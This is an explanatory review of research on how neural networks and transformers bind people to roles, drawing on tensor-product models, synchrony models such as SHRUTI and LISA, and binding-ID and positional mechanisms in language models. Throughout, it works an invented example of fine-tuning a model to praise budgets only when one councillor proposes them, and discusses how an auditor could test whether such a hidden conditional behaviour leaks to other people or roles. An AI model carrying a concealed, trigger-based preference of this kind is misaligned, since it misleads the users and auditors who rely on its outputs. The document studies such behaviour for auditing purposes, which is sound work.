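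McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They examined the hidden state at the full stop after sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", assuming that information about the whole sentence collects there. To check this, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that one vector, which it did without error for all seven models. It still made no errors when they replaced the vector with one computed from the equation, using subject, verb and object as roles. Earlier systems were markedly different. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) found that an equation without roles gave a fairly good approximation of most of the four sentence encoders tested.

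The separate network can show that the information is there and what form it takes, but not that the language model uses it. There is also some doubt about what the roles are. In "The spy helped the poet" and every sentence like it, the subject is the second word, so "subject" and "second word" are the same role. In tests on more varied sentences, including passives and sentences with several clauses, roles based on word position fitted much better than roles based on grammar. The full stop therefore seems to record mainly which word came where. Identifying the proposer in "The budget that Okafor opposes comes from Ruiz" would take a further step to work out what the order means.

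### Editing a role inside GPT-OSS

A more demanding experiment dealt with both problems. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion parameters, six tasks from arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced the model's hidden states for the input at every layer and let the model itself produce the answer. With roles suited to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on all six.

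The researchers could also alter a single binding. In one task, the model had to put sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The researchers subtracted the equation's vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model should then answer as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists", and edits of this type succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Over 31 types of edit in the six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

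In a further test on two of the grammar tasks, edits that respected the structure of the sentence usually worked, whereas edits that respected only word order usually failed. This is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles, not just word positions. However, the main clause of every sentence in the grammar tasks was active, so its subject was always the doer. The experiment therefore can't separate "subject" from "doer". Denning and colleagues did separate them, by comparing active sentences with passive ones.

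The researchers also found that editing the hidden state at a word was nearly enough to replace that word with another. To change a word's role, they had to edit the hidden states at many later words too, and success fell substantially if they did not. If the same is true of a councillor's name, a researcher could learn that Ruiz is present from the hidden state at the name, but would also have to examine those at later words to learn what Ruiz is doing.

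### Combinations missing from the fit

An equation with enough free parameters could fit the data even if its vector for "scientist as subject" were unrelated to its vector for "scientist as object". McCoy and colleagues therefore left some filler-role pairs out of the fitting data, then tested the equation on inputs that contained them. If the network stored each pair as a separate unit, the remaining data would give no information about the vectors for the missing pairs. The best strategy would then be to assign the leftover words to the leftover places at random, which is right one time in two for two missing pairs and one time in six for three.

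The equation did much better than this for all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. So these models build "scientist as subject" out of reusable parts, or at least their hidden states look as though they do.

This doesn't show that the language models could handle a combination absent from their training. The researchers withheld the pairs from their equation, but the models had already been trained on text that surely included plenty of scientists as subjects. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network might develop tidy, reusable representations only for combinations that occurred in its training. A model trained on text about Ruiz only as a proposer might therefore represent Ruiz less well as an opponent, and that weakness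 could be mistaken for a precise condition.

The models also follow the equation only approximately. For varied sentences, the network that reconstructs sentences from full stops was right 71 per cent of the time with real hidden states from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96 per cent with the equation's substitutes. McCoy and colleagues explain that the real hidden states contain a noisy version of a structure that the equation reproduces without the noise.

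### What the equation leaves out

The output after substitution can be correct even if the equation misses some of what is in a hidden state. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) report a stricter measure, R², which is the share of the variation in the hidden states' numbers that the equation accounts for. They used 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", covering every combination of subject, verb and object from 77 occupations and five verbs.

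| Type of model | Model | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | ModernBERT | 0.94 |
| Embedding model | EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 |
| Embedding model | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 |
| Language model | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 |
| Language model | Qwen3-8B | 0.71 |
| Language model | OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 |

An embedding model is built to summarise a text in one vector. Zhang and McCoy suggest that language models score lower because nobody trained their vector at a full stop to summarise the sentence. That is plausible, but it leaves open what the missing 26 to 36 per cent consists of.

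The equation probably captures the roles themselves. Using only the fitted equation, Zhang and McCoy built classifiers that read the subject, verb and object from Qwen3-8B's hidden states, each with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Some of the missing variation may be differences of degree. The equation treats a binding as either present or absent, whereas a real hidden state might represent "actor as subject" more strongly in one sentence than in another. In support of this, Zhang and McCoy used the equation to build a feature for each filler-role pair and let its strength vary with the real hidden state. These features reconstructed 98 to 99 per cent of the variation in the three language models.

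The variation that the equation misses could also include information about combinations. The equation adds a term for the actor as subject to a term for the chef as object, so it has no term for *this* subject together with *this* object. A language model may well compute something about the pair, for instance to predict what comes next. If fine-tuning made a model respond to Ruiz proposing while Okafor opposes, part of that response could lie in the missed variation. A good fit on ordinary sentences would then not rule out such a specific condition, and the lower fits for language models are even weaker evidence against one.

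### A worked illustration: one good representation, several readouts

The experiments above concern what a hidden state contains. A conditional behaviour also needs a later step that uses the hidden state to decide whether to praise the budget. The simplest such step is a linear readout, which takes the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed pattern. The higher the score, the warmer the praise. The hidden state and the readout can differ in quality, so each needs its own term. A *bound representation* is a hidden state from which we can recover who fills which role. A *specific readout* responds to only one binding, such as Ruiz as proposer.

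The numbers in this illustration are invented. All the vectors have length 1, and their dot products are:

- Ruiz and Chen: 0.8
- Ruiz and Okafor: 0.6
- Chen and Okafor: 0.5
- proposer and opponent: 0.5

With these vectors the network can unbind every role exactly, so its representation is perfect. Now suppose that fine-tuning adjusts only a linear readout that starts at zero, and that every example shows Ruiz proposing a budget. Each training step adds a little more of the pattern in the examples, so the readout ends up as Ruiz ⊗ proposer. Its score for any binding is the similarity of the filler to Ruiz multiplied by the similarity of the role to proposer:

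- Ruiz proposing: 1 × 1 = 1
- Chen proposing: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Ruiz opposing: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The behaviour spreads to similar councillors and similar roles, even though the network represents Chen and Ruiz distinctly and unbinding the proposer role would always return the right councillor.

Ignoring scores below 0.9 works when a text contains only one binding, but the scores of several bindings add up. "Ruiz proposes, Okafor opposes" scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and "Chen proposes, Ruiz opposes" scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. No cut-off on this readout can produce praise in the first case, where the trainer wanted it, and withhold it in the second.

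Contrast examples change the readout. If the trainer adds examples in which Chen proposes a budget and the score should be 0, the same training procedure replaces the Ruiz part of the pattern with

(Ruiz − 0.8 Chen) / 0.36.

Its dot product with Ruiz is (1 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 1, and with Chen it is (0.8 − 0.8) / 0.36 = 0, as the trainer wanted. With Okafor it is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.36 = 0.56, only slightly below the original 0.6, so Chen's examples did very little to correct the behaviour for Okafor.

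They can even make matters worse for someone else. Suppose a fourth councillor, Diaz, has a dot product of 0.7 with Ruiz and 0.4 with Chen. Diaz resembles Ruiz mostly in ways that Chen does not, and the correction gives those similarities more weight. Diaz's score rises from 0.7 to 1.06, above Ruiz's.

The last column of the table shows what happens when the trainer also includes examples of Ruiz and Chen opposing budgets, again with a target of 0.

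| Binding | Ruiz proposing only | Plus Chen proposing | Plus Ruiz and Chen opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz proposing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chen proposing | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Okafor proposing | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Diaz proposing | 0.7 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Ruiz opposing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Okafor opposing | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Length of the readout | 1 | 1.67 | 1.92 |

Correcting the role here works for all the councillors, including Okafor and Diaz, who appeared in none of the examples. It works because there are only two roles and the examples cover both. A third role, such as seconder of the budget, could leak the way Okafor does. Councillors are harder to cover than roles because there are more of them and new ones may appear at any time.

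A more precise readout is also more sensitive to noise, as the last row shows. A readout of length 1.67 responds up to 1.67 times as strongly to stray variation in the hidden state as a readout of length 1. The more alike two principals are, the longer the readout has to be to separate them. If the dot product between Ruiz and Chen were 0.95, the correction would make the readout about 3.2 times as long. If hidden states are as noisy as the results for GPT-OSS suggest, a behaviour that separates two very similar principals may be less reliable than one that treats them alike.

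Three of the four things that a fine-tuned model might have learned correspond to different readouts of this representation. A category association uses whatever Ruiz and Chen share. For example, the pattern (Ruiz + Chen) / 1.8 scores both of them 1, but it also scores Okafor 0.61, so even a party-wide preference would partly extend to someone in another party. An identity association scores Ruiz 1 in either role. A role-filler condition uses the dual vectors of both Ruiz and the proposer role. The fourth possibility, a goal with a replaceable principal, would have a readout that does not contain Ruiz. The network would store Ruiz under a further role, "principal", and compare whoever fills that role with whoever proposes the budget. Showing only that the hidden states contain bindings would not distinguish between these four possibilities.

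Even a measure that looks like a test of specificity can miss leakage. Zhang and McCoy's features are readouts much like the ones above, but they use the dual vector for the role and the plain vector for the filler. In the illustration, such a feature would give 1 for Ruiz proposing, 0 for Ruiz opposing and 0.8 for Chen proposing. Zhang and McCoy rate each feature by how often a sentence that contains its binding outscores one that does not, and the average was between 95 and nearly 100 per cent in all six models. That is a sensible test of whether a feature tracks its binding, but a feature that always gave 1 for Ruiz and 0.8 for Chen would be rated 100 per cent, and a behaviour that depended on it could praise both.

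Real fine-tuning alters many layers at once and may change the representations, for example by moving those of Ruiz and Chen further apart. A transformer also doesn't have to use a linear readout. It could unbind the proposer exactly, compare the result with Ruiz, and praise the budget only if the similarity is above 0.9, which would exclude Chen, Okafor and Diaz without any contrast examples about them. But favourable examples about Ruiz fit a threshold of 0.3 just as well as one of 0.9, and with the lower threshold the model would praise budgets from all four.

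## Binding by synchrony: temporary links and lasting ones

Tensor products separate "Ruiz proposes" from "Ruiz opposes" by multiplying vectors. A brain might make the same distinction through timing, with the neurons for Ruiz and the neurons for the proposer role firing at the same instants. The evidence that brains work this way is weak, but researchers who modelled the idea drew a useful distinction between links that last only as long as a thought and links that the brain stores.

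Each neuron in the early visual areas responds to a small part of the scene and to simple features, such as a colour or the slant of an edge. When someone looks at a red square and a green circle, the brain has to match each colour to its shape, as in the apple and pear example from Greff and colleagues. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, think this version of the problem probably has a simple solution, because the visual areas are laid out like maps and the brain can match colour to shape by location. They consider it much harder to join the parts of one large object when others partly cover it. Roles in a sentence seem closer to the hard case, because a role such as proposer has no location for the brain to use.

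Christoph von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, attributed the difficulty to the standard theory of the brain having no way to express relations between active cells. He proposed that cells representing parts of the same object fire in synchrony. A neuron's firing rate would still show how strongly its feature was present, and its timing would show which other neurons it was grouped with at that moment. The cells for "red" and "square" might fire together, and those for "green" and "circle" a few milliseconds later. Because a neuron could quickly switch groups, the brain would not need a dedicated neuron for every combination.

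### One gift, three phases

Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, used synchrony to try to explain how people who know millions of facts can draw simple conclusions within a few hundred milliseconds. They named their model SHRUTI in the 1993 journal version.

Their main example is "John gave Mary a book". The network has one node for each individual and one for each role: giver, recipient and object given. Switching on all six nodes would not distinguish this sentence from "Mary gave John a book". If the network also had to represent "Susan bought a car", it might produce what they call a ghost fact, that Susan gave John the car.

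SHRUTI avoids this by having nodes fire in a repeating cycle. A cycle takes about 10 milliseconds and a single pulse about 1 millisecond, so the cycle divides into ten time slices, or phases. John and "giver" fire in one phase, Mary and "recipient" in another, and the book and "object given" in a third. Each pair can use any phase, as long as no two pairs share one.

We can add two rules: whoever receives an object owns it, and whoever owns an object can sell it. The first rule is a set of connections from "recipient" to "owner" and from "object given" to "object owned". A node copies the timing of its input, so one cycle later "owner" fires in Mary's phase. The second rule then passes the phase on in the same way.

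| Phase | Individual | Role in the gift | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | Giver | | |
| 2 | Mary | Recipient | Owner | Possible seller |
| 3 | The book | Object given | Object owned | Object that can be sold |

The network has now inferred that Mary can sell the book. This takes about 20 milliseconds, no matter how many other rules the network contains. The connections run between roles and don't involve Mary, so they would work just as well for someone who had never received anything before, which is the kind of systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

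The number of phases limits how many individuals the network can keep apart. Ten would fit in theory, but real neurons are noisy, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the practical limit at about seven, close to a common estimate of how many things people can keep in mind. The limit applies to individuals rather than bindings, so Mary fills three roles but uses only one phase. Keeping more individuals apart also shortens the chain of reasoning the network can safely follow. If each connection can shift the timing by up to 5 per cent of a pulse, a network with seven individuals can follow a chain of four connections, and one with five individuals a chain of ten. Jacques Sougné later built a related model that predicted how the number of separate synchronies would constrain people's reasoning, and the results of an experiment seemed to agree.

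The basic version of SHRUTI can't hold two temporary facts about the same relation at once. Like Smolensky's simple roles, it fails when a text contains two proposals, because "proposer" then has to fire in phase with both councillors. Shastri and Ajjanagadde outline an extension that allows several such facts.

SHRUTI gives each individual a separate node, so Chen's similarity to Ruiz would not by itself trigger anything meant for Ruiz. *Distributed Representations of Structure* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1997) combines synchrony with overlapping patterns in LISA, a model of how people find and use analogies. LISA represents individuals and roles as patterns of activity over many shared units of meaning, and each individual's pattern fires in step with the pattern for its role. Hummel and Holyoak (2003) explain that the shared units make the model flexible, while the timing makes it sensitive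 to structure. Such a model could recognise that Chen's proposing a budget is like Ruiz's proposing one, and match Chen to Ruiz instead of to Ruiz's opponent. Analogy depends on such matches, but they could also let a behaviour meant for Ruiz carry over to Chen, as happens with overlapping vectors in a tensor product.

### The case against synchrony in the brain

Shadlen and Movshon objected that the theory describes how the brain marks a binding but not how it works out which features belong together. SHRUTI has a similar gap. Its reasoning begins once John and "giver" are firing in phase, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde leave it to others to explain how hearing a sentence brings this about.

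Something also has to detect which cells are firing together. A neuron that responds only when one particular group does so is a dedicated neuron for that combination, and synchrony was supposed to make such neurons unnecessary.

Shadlen and Movshon also doubted that a neuron in the cortex could distinguish meaningful synchrony from coincidence. They imagined a neuron with just ten inputs, each firing at random about ten times a second. Four of the inputs would fire within 5 milliseconds of one another only about once a second, so such an event could serve as a signal. But a real cortical neuron has between 3,000 and 10,000 inputs and receives several hundred excitatory pulses for each one it sends, so practically every pulse coincides with others in any window of 5 to 10 milliseconds. The rhythms that supporters of the theory reported also had a cycle of only about 25 milliseconds. If synchrony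 is accurate only to within 5 to 10 milliseconds, each cycle can hold two to five separate groups, fewer than SHRUTI needs.

The experimental support was weaker than its fame suggested. In the best-known result, from anaesthetised cats, neurons about 7 millimetres apart fired in step most when a single bar crossed the areas they responded to, less when two separate bars did, and least when the bars moved in opposite directions. Shadlen and Movshon point out that the original report contained only two cases of this. They describe a more direct test by Lamme and Spekreijse, who recorded from monkeys judging which part of a display was the figure and which the background. Pairs of neurons were no more synchronised when both responded to the same region than when they responded to different ones. That test was also limited, because it did not examine the trials on which the monkeys made mistakes.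 *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reports a stricter experiment using partly hidden objects. In the motion-sensitive area it examined, synchrony again depended little on which features belonged together.

The theory still has defenders, including Wolf Singer, whose laboratory produced much of the early evidence. He argues that synchrony lets the brain bind scattered neurons flexibly, and has replied to critics who consider the rhythms too volatile to do this. Some evidence from human memory also supports the theory. People who remember a feature but attach it to the wrong object show less regular rhythms while holding the items in mind, although weaker rhythms could also be a by-product of a memory that is failing for some other reason. Von der Malsburg's own later work, *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (von der Malsburg, 2018), emphasises structured network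 fragments that form through self-organisation.

Engineers can give an artificial network phases without imitating neurons. One method makes each unit's output a complex number, whose size represents how strongly a feature is present and whose angle represents the object it belongs to. Another uses oscillating units that synchronise with one another. Standard transformers use neither method. Their hidden states consist of real numbers, which have a size but no firing time. Many transformers rotate some of their vectors, but the angle depends on a word's position in the text, not on who is doing what. Transformers therefore need some other way to make temporary links within a prompt.

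### Storing a fact about one individual

When the nodes for Mary and "recipient" stop firing, SHRUTI keeps no record that they fired together. To store the gift as a fact, the network needs a lasting structure that responds when the nodes for the right individuals fire in phase with the nodes for the right roles. Shastri and Ajjanagadde call this structure a temporal pattern matcher.

Suppose the network has stored "Ruiz proposes the budget". The matcher is a node that fires only if it receives an unbroken signal for a whole cycle. The signal comes from a node for proposing. Each role node interrupts the signal whenever it fires, and the node for the stored filler can cancel the interruption, but only by firing at the same instant. This gives four cases:

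- When Ruiz proposes the budget, Ruiz fires together with "proposer" and the budget together with "measure proposed". Both interruptions are cancelled, and the matcher fires.
- When Okafor proposes the budget and Ruiz opposes it, "proposer" fires in Okafor's phase. Ruiz is active too, but at the wrong moment, so the interruption gets through and the matcher stays silent.
- When Chen proposes the budget, the matcher stays silent for the same reason.
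- When the text does not mention who proposed the budget, "proposer" never fires. Nothing interrupts the signal on Ruiz's behalf, so the matcher fires.

The second case is the role swap that an identity association gets wrong. Shastri and Ajjanagadde intended the result in the fourth case, because they designed the matcher to answer questions. Someone who knows that John gave Mary a book should answer yes when asked whether anyone gave Mary a book. But if the same design triggered praise, the model would wrongly praise any budget whose proposer the text left out.

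Shastri and Ajjanagadde did not explain how a passing pattern turns into a lasting structure. *A Model of Rapid Memory Formation in the Hippocampal System* (Shastri, 1997) proposes an answer for the hippocampus and surrounding areas, which people need to remember events. In the model, when a cell receives pulses from a role and a filler at the same time, those two connections strengthen and the other connections to the cell weaken. From then on, the cell fires only when that role and filler are in phase. Storing an event takes about 20 cycles of 25 to 35 milliseconds each, or less than a second in total.

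The model also needs cells that detect errors. Suppose it has stored that John gave Mary a book on Tuesday. "Did John give Mary a book?" and "Did John give Mary a book on Friday?" each match three of the stored bindings, but the answer to the first is yes and to the second is no, so counting matches can't distinguish them. An error detector responds when a role is active without its stored filler. Shastri predicts that serious damage to the areas containing these detectors would make people accept too many false versions of events.

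This partly answers the complaint about dedicated neurons. The brain could not have dedicated cells for everything a person might think, but it could have enough for what a person has actually stored. Shastri estimates that the system could store about 50,000 events containing 200,000 different bindings, drawn from 2,000 roles and 50,000 individuals. Those roles and individuals could pair up in 100 million ways, so the brain would need detectors for only 0.2 per cent of the possible pairs.

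### What fine-tuning would have to store

A language model similarly has temporary hidden states and lasting weights, and fine-tuning changes the weights. If the comparison with SHRUTI holds, fine-tuning cannot store the link between Ruiz and "proposer" in a particular text, because the model has to make that link again each time it reads the text. Fine-tuning would have to store a detector that responds to the link, and rely on the rest of the model to make the link. This is an inference from models of the brain, and work on SHRUTI and LISA has not established it for language models.

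If the inference is right, the behaviour can be only as precise as the model's tracking of who proposed what. In the minutes of a long meeting with twenty councillors and a dozen measures, a model that mixes up the proposers should also start praising the wrong budgets or missing the right ones. A tester could gradually lengthen the minutes, ask the model who proposed each budget, and compare its wrong answers with its misplaced praise. If both kinds of error rose together, that would suggest that the answers and the praise depend on the same temporary links. If the praise followed Ruiz's name however well the model answered, it would more likely depend on something simpler.

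A detector of this type could also respond to wordings absent from the training examples. In SHRUTI, a stored fact about owning does not directly match a sentence about giving, but a rule can carry Mary's phase from "recipient" to "owner" and produce a match. Similarly, a language model that already represents "Ruiz tabled the budget" as a kind of proposing might respond to it with praise after training only on the word "proposes". This would spare the trainer from listing every paraphrase and an auditor from finding the exact wording used in training.

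The comparison is weakest in learning. Shastri's cells form detectors from a role and a filler that fire together, so what they learn includes the link between the two. Fine-tuning isn't restricted in this way, and if every example shows Ruiz proposing, the model may instead learn to associate the behaviour with Ruiz regardless of role. Such examples also leave open whether a detector should look for Ruiz as proposer or only for the absence of any other proposer. To settle this, the trainer would need contrast examples with no named proposer, and a tester can check the result with a sentence such as "A budget came before the council on Tuesday".

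## How language models keep track of who has what in a prompt

Experiments since 2023 suggest that a transformer links a name to what the prompt says about it by giving both something like a shared label. The label often amounts to "first person mentioned" or "second person mentioned". This is a problem for tying a behaviour to a specific person, such as Ruiz, who may be mentioned first in one prompt and second in another.

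In the basic task, a model reads a prompt that gives two people one attribute each, then answers a question about one of them. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. A model may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it can learn that Bob lives there only from the prompt.

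To find out where the model keeps this link, researchers exchange hidden states between runs:

1. They run the model on one prompt and save its hidden states at every word.
2. They do the same with a second prompt about other people and countries.
3. They return to the first run and replace the hidden states at one word, such as "France", with those from the matching word in the second run.
4. They ask the question and see whether the answer changes.

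If it does, the replaced hidden states contained information that the model uses.

### Labels that tie a name to a country

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID. Alice and France both get label 0, and Bob and Thailand both get label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country that has Bob's label.

This hypothesis makes two predictions, which they tested on a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They call the first *factorisability*. If the hidden states at "France" contain only the country and its label, then replacing them with the hidden states for the first country in another prompt, say Italy, should make the model answer that Alice lives in Rome and Bob still lives in Bangkok. The model's answers changed as predicted.

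The second prediction is *position independence*, which means the model should match labels wherever the words stand. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information until the two names, or the two countries, had in effect swapped places. If the link had depended on position, the answers would have switched, but they hardly changed, apart from a slight general preference for countries that came later.

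Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the model simply adds the label to the word:

hidden state at "Alice" ≈ vector for Alice + vector for label 0.

They estimated the difference between labels 0 and 1 by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to one hidden state and subtracting it from the other swaps the labels without changing the names or countries. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the original prompt.

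| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the two countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the two names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets restored the correct answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Addition works because the model keeps a separate sum at each word, and the shared label connects these sums, much as a shared phase connects an individual to a role in SHRUTI. A single sum of the vectors for everything in a sentence would lose the information about who did what. The labels also have to be far enough apart. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two labels close together, a smaller LLaMA model did no better than chance.

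The labels are not specific to capitals. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones they had estimated from the capitals task or from other tasks. The model answered correctly 88 per cent of the time with labels from the capitals task, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 87 per cent with labels from prompts that list all the people before all the countries, 80 per cent with labels from a task about fruit, and 71 per cent with labels from a task about coloured shapes. It fell to 47 per cent with labels from a task with longer, biographical attributes. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such labels, but Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model linked attributes to entities directly.

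### First, second, third

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the labels differ largely by order of mention. Their prompts put seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M. They took the hidden state at the box's letter in the question and looked for the directions in which it varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the boxes fell along one of these directions in the order the prompt introduced them.

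Moving the hidden state for Box Z along this direction in steps changed the model's answer from the coffee to the stone, then to the map, and so on through the list. Some steps repeated or skipped an object because each position in the order covers a range along the direction.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction simply recorded how many words came before by putting filler words of various lengths in front of the list, which moves every box further along without changing the order. The values still followed the order and had almost no correlation with the amount of filler. The order also showed up nearly as strongly when they rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes were merely scattered around, with nothing in any box. So this direction mostly encodes the order of items and contains little information about whether those items are related.

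### Three ways to find the answer

Counting works well in short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", and found that models combine three methods of retrieval:

- The *positional* mechanism uses the group's place in the list. If the question is about Joe, the model looks in the second group.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question. The model looks for whatever the prompt links to "Joe".
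- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the word that is the answer.

The third method makes sense because a transformer computes the hidden states at each word only from that word and the ones before it. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden states at "tea" can therefore include information about Tim, but not the other way round. The model can answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for a word that it has marked with Tim. The same search fails for "Who loves tea?" because the hidden states at "Tim" contain nothing about tea. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea", retrieves it when the question mentions tea, and follows it back to "Tim".

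In an ordinary prompt all three methods lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts that lead them to different answers. In the first prompt of one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last word of the second prompt into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

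| What the model uses from the copied hidden state | What it finds in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: second group | Joe loves jam | Jam |
| Word in the question: Ann | Ann loves ale | Ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing | Tim loves tea | Tea |

The third row doesn't settle whether the copied hidden state contained a pointer or the answer itself, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt's answer to "cod", which did not occur in the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the hidden state at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the hidden state at the earlier layer contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

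Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated a group near the beginning or end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one position indicated, which suggests that the models tracked position only roughly there. Where position was unreliable, models used the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism when it came last, and both when it came in between. In tests on two of the models with every list length from 3 to 20, position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew.

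The researchers then wrote an equation to predict how strongly the model would favour each group *i*:

score(*i*) = bell curve around the positional group + bonus if *i* is the lexical group + bonus if *i* is the reflexive group.

The bell curve can be wider for groups in the middle, to allow for the blurring. The equation was fitted to Gemma 2 2B's answers for combinations of the three positions. A list of 20 groups allows 8,000 such combinations. On a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities match the model's exactly, the equation scored 0.95 on average. An equation that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for giving every group the same probability.

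The 0.95 measures how well the equation predicts the model's answers when the researchers made the mechanisms conflict, not how accurately the model answers questions. When they made position agree with one of the other two mechanisms, the model consistently chose the group that both indicated.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same three mechanisms when they varied the wording and put irrelevant sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and position was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

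*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) provides further support for two of the mechanisms. It separates order of mention from word identity in the vectors that attention heads compare.

### Proposer and opponent as separate cells

In all these tasks each name has one kind of link, such as what a person loves. But a councillor can propose one measure and oppose another, so the model also has to record which link is which. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses texts that give each person several attributes, such as a city of birth and a different city of residence. From the hidden state at each attribute, the researchers could read one number for the person and another for the relation. When they plotted the hidden states along the two directions that best predicted these numbers,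 the attributes formed a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B both use this grid. When the researchers moved an attribute's hidden state across the grid, the model favoured that attribute most when the state was in the cell that matched the question. Disturbing the grid directions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect.

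The grid occupies only about two to five directions out of thousands. This may partly explain why Denning and colleagues found that roles barely affect the hidden state as a whole.

In this scheme, Ruiz as proposer and Ruiz as opponent would belong in different cells, so a behaviour could depend on one and not the other. But the numbers again follow order of introduction, and relations with similar meanings produce similar hidden states. A behaviour trained on "proposes" might therefore carry over to "co-sponsors" more easily than to "opposes". Dai and colleagues also leave open what happens when someone's role changes partway through a text.

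Information in a prompt can override familiar associations. In one test, the text implied the sex of a nurse and a chief executive. The researchers could read the correct person from the grid 95 per cent of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94 per cent when it contradicted it. A model that associates Ruiz with budgets can presumably still register that Okafor proposed this one.

### When models lose track

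Language models make errors on some sentences that people find easy. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." When asked what Alice prepares, Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger open models regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the test, succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

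The likely cause is that "food" has to carry two links at once. In Qwen3-32B, Bogdan and Lindsey found that the hidden states at words about one person also contain information about the previous person, in a separate set of directions. The model used this information to identify who came after Alice in a list, but not to name the person with a given trait, although a simple classifier could have extracted the answer from it.

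A role-swapping test could have the same problem. Suppose a tester writes, "Ruiz proposes and Okafor opposes the budget. Okafor proposes and Ruiz opposes the road plan." If the model praises the road plan, its behaviour may ignore roles, or it may have misread who proposed the plan. The tester should repeat the test with one fact per sentence.

Long lists also cause errors. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model can handle before its accuracy falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the limit ranged from 3 to 24 pairs, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with more modern methods. These small models read bare lists followed by random tokens, so the results are only weak evidence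 of how many councillors a leading model could follow.

A model can still hold the right link when it gives a wrong answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models eight pairs each and trained a simple classifier to read the right answer from the hidden state. On questions the models got wrong, the classifier was right about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Pushing the hidden state towards the classifier's answer raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 percentage points, but it also made some correct answers wrong.

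This complicates comparing a model's misplaced praise with its mistakes about who proposed what. A trained behaviour might draw on a link that the model fails to use when answering questions. The model could then name the wrong proposer and still praise the right budget, so a mismatch between the two kinds of error would not prove that the praise depends on the name alone.

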